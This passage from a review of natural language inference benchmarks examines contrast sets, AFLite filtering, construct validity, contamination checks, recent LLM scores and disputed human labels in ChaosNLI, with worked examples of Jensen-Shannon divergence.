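The human scores come from the researchers themselves, who answered items that other team members had changed. Gardner and colleagues call human results on the original and changed items comparable, which is fair except for Quoref, where people scored almost seven points lower on the changed items. On ROPES, the model's score fell by 15 points and people's by three, so extra difficulty explains little of the model's drop.

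Consistency is low partly because a model has to get both versions of an item right. If a model's errors on the two versions of the IMDb items were independent, it would get both right about 0.938 × 0.842 = 79% of the time, close to the actual 77.8%. Consistency well below the product of the two accuracies would be better evidence that a model ignores the change.

In NLI, changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis defeats cues in the hypothesis, but it can introduce a new cue in the premise. If every changed version of the exothermic pair mentions a "well-cooled" reactor and has the label neutral, a model can learn to answer "neutral" whenever it finds the word "cooled". Two more kinds of item would prevent this:

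- The reactor is "well-lit" instead of "well-cooled". The mixture still got very hot, so the label is entailment.
- The reactor is well-cooled, and the hypothesis is that the reaction released heat. This is also an entailment, because cooling a reaction doesn't stop it from releasing heat.

Like Bowman and Dahl, Gardner and colleagues advise against letting one model's mistakes shape the test. They also prefer to have the dataset's builders make the changes, rather than crowd workers, because the builders know best what the test is supposed to measure. Most changes took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

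### Filtering out predictable items

Adversarial filtering removes items that are too easy to predict, instead of adding new ones. The best-known method is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of puzzles about what a word refers to. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. It works like this:

1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
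2. Split these items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a very simple classifier on the numbers for the training part, and have it predict the labels of the held-out part.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with different random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as they are above a chosen threshold.
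6. Start again from step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when too few items are above the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

For example, *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a paper on the order of events in a text, used 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. If an item is held out ten times and the classifiers get it right nine times, its score is 0.9 and the filter removes it.

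The tester does not have to know in advance what the cues are, which is the method's main attraction. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI three times, using a different model in step 1 each time, and then trained and tested several models on what was left:

| | Full SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
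| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs, so the smaller training set explains little of its 30-point loss. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the filtered set gives a more accurate estimate of what models can do. That conclusion seems too strong, because people's scores also fell by ten points. They acknowledge that the filter may remove items that are genuinely easy. Phang and colleagues tested 18 models with a modified version of AFLite and found that it also tends to keep items on which annotators disagree.

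Difficulty also depends on the choice of model in step 1. RoBERTa leads BERT by about one point on the full data, by ten points after filtering with BERT, and by six points after filtering with RoBERTa.

In a test of knowledge, AFLite may also remove sound items about well-known facts and keep those about facts that RoBERTa hasn't learned. RoBERTa has learned many facts from its training text, and the numbers it produces for an item can reflect them. The simple classifiers may then predict an item correctly because those numbers reflect the fact that Tauranga is in New Zealand, and AFLite can't distinguish this from a cue.

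Filtering the training data didn't particularly help with knowledge either. In a separate experiment, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI down to 182,000 pairs, trained RoBERTa on them and tested it on other datasets. On HANS's non-entailed constituent items, accuracy rose from 21.7% with the full training data to 38.5% with the filtered data. On the knowledge group of the GLUE diagnostic set, RoBERTa scored 51.8% with the full data, 53.9% with the filtered data and 56.4% with a random sample of the same size.

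If a tester already suspects particular cues, targeting them directly is safer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) did this for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Their classifier used only six features of an answer's wording, including its length and number of negations, and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.715. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

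They then removed the question-and-answer pairs that most strengthened the pattern, which left 476 of the 790 and lowered the AUC to 0.528. Reducing the test to the same size with AFLite gave an AUC of 0.603. This comparison favours their method, since it measures the features that their method targets. Their method still has an advantage over AFLite for testing knowledge, because the length of a sentence carries no information about where Tauranga is. Negation is less clear-cut, since the right answer to a question about a misconception often contains a "no". Namjoo and colleagues also warn that a low AUC does not prove that a test is free of cues, because the classifier never receives the question and considers only six features.

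### What a test can pass without proving

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to study traits they cannot observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the same distinction to language models, where we observe a benchmark score and infer the ability behind it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, points out that if the link between the two is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

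The six checks can show that a test set is a poor measure of knowledge-based inference, but they can't establish that it is a good one. Gardner and colleagues make this point about contrast sets, which they say have only negative predictive power. Failing a contrast set shows that a model has not learned the right distinction, but passing shows only that it handled the changes somebody thought of, and nobody can write every possible change to an item.

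Another check is to compare the test's results with those of other tests. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks. A test of knowledge-based inference should rank models much as other such tests do, and somewhat differently from a quiz on the same facts. If it ranks them exactly as the quiz does, it may only be measuring which models know more.

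Tests that seem to measure the same thing can rank models differently. Porada (2025) found this with coreference tests in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, and attributed it partly to their builders' different definitions of coreference. NLI has the same problem because its datasets define entailment differently.

Agreement between tests can also be misleading. Kearns suggests that using many benchmarks should improve our estimate of an ability because the errors of individual tests average out, but this works only when the errors are unrelated. If several NLI datasets contain similar cues because their builders used similar instructions, averaging the scores does not remove the error they cause. Kearns also finds that the abilities researchers extract from many benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size. Larger models tend to do better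 on most tests, so two tests can agree closely across a range of models even if they measure different abilities. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative.

A test can also sample too little of the knowledge it is supposed to cover, which matters most for domain theories. A model could pass every check on the exothermic pair with two stored rules, that exothermic reactions make things hot and that cooling prevents this. To find out whether the model has the theory, a tester needs items that follow from the same principles but not from those rules. For instance, if the reaction happens in an open beaker of water that is already boiling, the extra heat produces more steam, and the water gets hardly any hotter.

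## What recent models score and how far disputed labels limit the reading

Companies that release large language models now rarely report NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found only one major release whose paper included any. That paper, for GPT-3 in 2020, reported low scores on Adversarial NLI. They therefore tested six newer models themselves and presented the results in April 2025 at NAACL, a language-processing conference.

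### Six models on five datasets

Three of the models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The other three are Mistral's Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. All six are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The tests were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, abductive NLI and the third and hardest round of Adversarial NLI, whose items crowd workers wrote to fool a model. Each prompt listed the possible labels as lettered options, and the model's answer was the letter to which it assigned the highest probability.

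Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on everything except abductive NLI. One example raised scores a lot, a few more raised them a little, and the gains levelled off at around ten. With examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some datasets, but none got above 70% on Adversarial NLI.

One solved example can't teach a model much about the world. It more likely shows the model what kind of answer to give, and perhaps how neutral differs from contradiction in that dataset. A low score without examples is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot draw the inferences.

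The 70% on Adversarial NLI is much higher than the 44% RoBERTa scored on the third round's test items, even after training on the first three rounds. The comparison is a little unfair to RoBERTa, though, because workers wrote those items to fool versions of RoBERTa. Madaan and colleagues also used the development items instead of the test items.

### Whether the models had already seen the tests

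Contamination means that test items also occur in a model's training text. To look for it, Madaan and colleagues searched for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a test item shares with the training text. An item's contamination score is the share of its tokens that belong to such a run, and items above a chosen threshold count as contaminated. The estimated benefit to the model is

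gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on the uncontaminated items.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right. If 400 items are contaminated and it gets 360 of those right, it gets 440 of the other 600 right, or 73.3%. Including the contaminated items raises its score by 6.7 points, from 73.3% to 80%, although those items might also be easier.

The check found almost no gain from overlap with the training text. HANS had hardly any overlap. SNLI and MultiNLI had a lot, probably because their premises come from public sources, but a premise without its hypothesis and label reveals little about the answer. Nearly every item in Adversarial NLI shared at least one run of text with the training data. The lowest threshold showed an apparent gain, but so few clean items remained that it was probably noise.

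Madaan and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain the high scores, but their check leaves open how much contamination there was in the Llama and Mistral models. They ran it on two models they had trained themselves, not on any of the six whose scores they report, and Meta and Mistral may have used quite different training text. The smaller of the two models never scored above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, so it could hardly have shown a gain from contamination on those benchmarks. The check also searched for identical runs of tokens, which misses reworded or translated items.

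### Newer scores, and the missing ones

There appear to be no published SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS or Adversarial NLI scores for the most capable 2026 models from the leading companies. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) also describes such reports as scarce, because developers have moved on to broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. The nearest results for stronger models come from other tasks, such as Gemini 3 Flash's 98% on syllogisms, which need no world knowledge, and GPT-5.1's 57% to 61% on CommonWhy, where models answer in their own words.

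Dikaios and colleagues published their own results in November 2026, but for small models from 2024 and early 2025. These are the best accuracies they found for each model after trying different numbers of solved examples:

| Model | MultiNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 50.4% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 68.9% | 87.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 80.7% | 74.6% |
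| Gemma 2 (9B) | 80.9% | 86.4% |

Fine-tuned models scored higher on MultiNLI years earlier, with T5 reaching 92.2% in 2019. But T5 had trained on hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI pairs, which exposed it to the dataset's labelling conventions and cues, so its lead over Gemma 2 does not show that it was better at inference.

Llama 3.1 ranks fourth on MultiNLI and first on SciTail, a dataset made from science questions. Dikaios and colleagues suggest that it understands science better than the other models, but they add that the Llama models may have been trained on some of the test data, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

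The number of examples in the prompt also made a big difference. With only a few, Phi-4-mini performed very poorly on MultiNLI, and with just one it gave nearly every pair the same label. With 15, it scored almost as well as Gemma 2. Tests using only the short prompts would have made Phi-4-mini look incapable of the task.

### When an error may not be an error

To see how much room for improvement was left, Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, their largest model, had got wrong. In every one, they found at least some ambiguity about the right label. They print two of these errors, together with an item that the model got officially right, and the labels that 100 people gave each item:

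| Premise | Hypothesis | Labels from 100 people | Official label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit | Annexing Cuba is a great idea. | 69 contradiction, 31 neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |
| I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. | I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. | 66 entailment, 32 neutral, 2 contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
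| Sorry but that's how it is. | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it. | 48 entailment, 40 contradiction, 12 neutral | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The model loses a point on the Liddy item for giving the answer that two-thirds of people chose, and gains a point on the last item for an answer that most people did not choose.

Disagreement over the Cuba item is a less convincing excuse for the model's answer. More than two-thirds of people did not agree with the model, and some answers to a disputed question can still be better than others.

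Forty errors is also a small sample. The model's accuracy was at most about 90%, so it must have made around 1,000 errors or more on the development set. Even if Madaan and colleagues picked the 40 at random, up to about 7% of the rest could be plain mistakes without any appearing in the sample. The printed examples all come from ChaosNLI, a collection of items on which people had already disagreed. If the other errors did too, it is not surprising that all 40 were open to dispute.

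### Fifty judgements, then a hundred

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement over labels is simply carelessness. They took 500 pairs from five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and asked 50 people to judge each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable workers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

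If people agree on the answer and merely make random errors, their judgements should form one cluster around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by fitting two statistical models to each pair's judgements, one with a single cluster and one that could have several, and comparing how well they predicted ten held-back judgements. Under the second model, most pairs had only one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. These extra clusters tended to improve the predictions, so the splits were mostly real and would probably reappear with new people.

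ChaosNLI measures the same thing with the ordinary three labels. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each of the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI development items on which only three of the five original labels agreed. It also relabelled the abductive NLI development set. Workers first had to pass a short test. About one in ten of the items they then labelled was a hidden check with an agreed answer, and workers who got too many of these wrong could not continue.

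The most common new label differed from the official one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These mismatched items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MultiNLI development set. If the official labels of all the other items are right, a model that always gave the most popular answer would score about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MultiNLI.

Disputed labels seriously limit what MultiNLI scores can show about world knowledge. The TaxiNLI annotators found that 6% of MultiNLI pairs need such knowledge, and the share of pairs with doubtful official labels is nearly as large. A model could go from 91% to 93% on MultiNLI without improving at using facts.

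Even so, disputed labels do not account for all the errors. Nie, Zhou and Bansal asked a second group of 100 people to label 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI, and scored that group's most common answer as if it were a model's:

| | MultiNLI items, official label | MultiNLI items, new majority label | SNLI items, official label | SNLI items, new majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 67.4% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |
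| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Second group of people | 66% | 86% | 77.5% | 94% |

Against the official MultiNLI labels, the second group did no better than RoBERTa. Against the new majority labels, it beat Llama 3.1 405B by 16 points on MultiNLI and 27 on SNLI. Matching the most common answer among 100 people is hard, since one person working alone would often be in the minority. But the majority answer on these items is predictable, and the models frequently missed it.

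Not all of Llama 3.1 405B's errors are on heavily disputed items. The ChaosNLI items make up about 16% of MultiNLI's development set, and the model's answer differed from the official label on 36% of them, or about 6% of the whole set. If its overall accuracy was 90%, another 4% of the set consists of errors on the remaining items, where at least four of the five original labels agreed.

Newer models that reason before they answer have not changed these results much. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from 2025 on ChaosNLI, including Qwen3-30B-Thinking, Olmo-3-32B-Think and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. After reasoning, the models scored 75% to 78% on the SNLI items and 61% to 69% on the MultiNLI items. Reasoning raised all seven scores on SNLI but lowered five of the seven on MultiNLI, where Seed-OSS-36B fell from 70.5%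 to 61.4%. These scores cover only disputed items, so they are not comparable with ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI scores.

### Different background knowledge, different labels

Careful readers can reach different labels by adding different background knowledge (K) to the premise. In one ChaosNLI item, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labels were entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones were neutral. Readers will choose entailment if they assume that people wearing headphones are playing music, but not if they think of podcasts and phone calls.

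In another item, a man sees Adrin's hands "cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is that Adrin was preparing to fire. The official label is neutral, but 94 of the 100 people chose entailment. They presumably knew that cocking a pistol makes it ready to fire. A reader who didn't know this would have no reason to draw the conclusion.

In a third and more troubling item, the premise is that Joseph Lister pioneered the use of carbolic acid to keep wounds clean and James Young Simpson experimented with chloroform as an anaesthetic. The hypothesis is that they were the only ones to use these substances for this purpose. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reports 65 neutral labels, 21 contradiction and 14 entailment. The premise alone doesn't settle the matter, but anyone who knows that other doctors used both substances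 has good grounds for choosing contradiction. The best-informed readers are then in the minority, and a model that chooses contradiction for the same reason is marked wrong.

These explanations are guesses, because ChaosNLI did not ask people for their reasons. Choi mainly tested a rival explanation, that people disagree because words such as "not", "every" and "most" make sentences hard to reason about. A program tagged such words across all 3,113 items. The tagged words explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement and could not be used to identify the items that people disagreed about most. Choi lists background knowledge, reading habits and tolerance for vagueness as other possible sources but did not measure them.

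Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found some indirect evidence about knowledge. They showed people two words, two sentences containing those words, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. People disagreed more when they had more context, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The variance of the judgements was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For the words "boating" and "picnicking", people largely agreed that one might or might not imply the other. But after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that the sentence about picnicking was false.

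Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default readings of single words, while a paragraph gives them more chances to use world knowledge and guess at the writer's purpose. They call the result exploratory because long texts are also more tiring to judge. Tiredness should have less effect on their measure of separate clusters, which rose from words to sentences but was about the same for sentences and paragraphs.

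### Comparing a model with a crowd

A model gives each label a probability, so we can compare its probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let p be the people's shares, q the model's probabilities, and m the average of the two. Then

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m),

where each sum runs over the three labels, and a label with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. Nie, Zhou and Bansal report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. Both go by the abbreviation JSD, so it is easy to compare figures that are on different scales.

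Take the Cuba item, where p is 0.31 for neutral and 0.69 for contradiction. Suppose a model gives neutral a probability of 0.90 and contradiction 0.10. The averages are 0.605 and 0.395, so

- the first sum is 0.31 × log₂(0.31/0.605) + 0.69 × log₂(0.69/0.395) = 0.256;
- the second sum is 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.605) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.395) = 0.318.

Half of each gives a divergence of 0.287, and the distance is 0.54. Here is the same calculation for two more invented models:

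| Probability of neutral | Probability of contradiction | Official result | Divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Wrong | 0.287 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Wrong | 0.043 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | Right | 0.176 | 0.42 |

The model in the second row spreads its probability across the labels and gets the item wrong, but its prediction is closer to the annotators' distribution of labels than that of the model that puts all its probability on the correct label.

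Nie, Zhou and Bansal calculated the average distance from the crowd for nine fine-tuned models, including BERT, RoBERTa and BART, and also for their second group of people:

| Compared with the first 100 people | SNLI items | MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| The closest of the nine models | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Equal probability for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 |

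On the MultiNLI items, even the closest model was slightly further from the crowd's labels than a program that gives every label the same probability. The two groups of people differed about as little as two random samples of 100 from the same population would by chance (between 0.04 and 0.08, by a rough calculation). The splits in the labels are therefore stable features of the items, at least for this population of crowd workers.

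The six models that Madaan and colleagues tested were closer to the crowd than BERT or the equal-probability program, but much further from it than the second group of people were. Larger models were closer than smaller ones, which had not reliably been the case in 2020.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning brought six of their seven models closer to the crowd on both the SNLI and the MultiNLI items. They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the MultiNLI items, the choice of reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of model reading it explained 83% of the variation in distance from the crowd. So the reasoning determined which label the model ranked first but had much less effect on how the model spread its probability over the labels. Their distances on MultiNLI are around 0.08, which looks close to the 0.070 for people, but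 the figures can't be compared because Chen and colleagues use a different method to convert a model's raw scores into probabilities.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares GPT-5's labels with people's on a task outside NLI. The divergence between GPT-5's labels and people's was 0.47, compared with 0.35 between groups of people. These figures are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do on ChaosNLI, because the task and labels are different and the figures are divergences, not their square roots.

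Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and the ChaosNLI paper both recommend scoring models against the whole spread of human answers. This works for predicting how ordinary readers will interpret a sentence, but it is less suitable for inference that needs specialist knowledge. Most people would probably call the ferrous sulfate pair neutral because they don't know the formula, and a model without that knowledge could match their answers perfectly.

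### Lappin's assessment

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (June 2026), the linguist Shalom Lappin accepts that language models do well on test items similar to their training data. But he judges them to be "still at a significant distance from human performance" on general inference that depends on word meaning and world knowledge, especially across specialist fields. He thinks they rely mainly on recognising patterns.

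His evidence on NLI comes from three lines of work:

- In 2019, Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis found that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when the test pairs came from a different dataset than the training pairs.
- In 2021, Talman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on pairs that they had corrupted until the sentences were meaningless, and tested it on normal pairs. They also did the reverse. BERT scored far higher than it should have if it had needed the meaning of the sentences.
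- On MSciNLI, the set of sentence pairs from computing papers, RoBERTa scored lower than both experts and non-experts, and Llama 2 and Mistral scored far lower.

The first two are good evidence that BERT relied on cues in its training data, which agrees with the work on annotation artifacts and HANS. The third is weaker support than it seems. RoBERTa scored within three points of the non-experts, and its score fell by only about two points when the test pairs came from a different area of computing than the training pairs, whereas Lappin describes a rapid decline on unfamiliar material. Llama 2's low score also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

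The larger problem is that the models are old. BERT dates from 2018, RoBERTa from 2019, and Llama 2 and the first Mistral model from 2023. Lappin cites newer models for medical images and planning, but not for NLI. His conclusion could still be right about the models of 2026, but these experiments did not test them. A direct test would not be hard to run, because MSciNLI already has scores for experts and non-experts, and a 2026 model could label the same sample of pairs.
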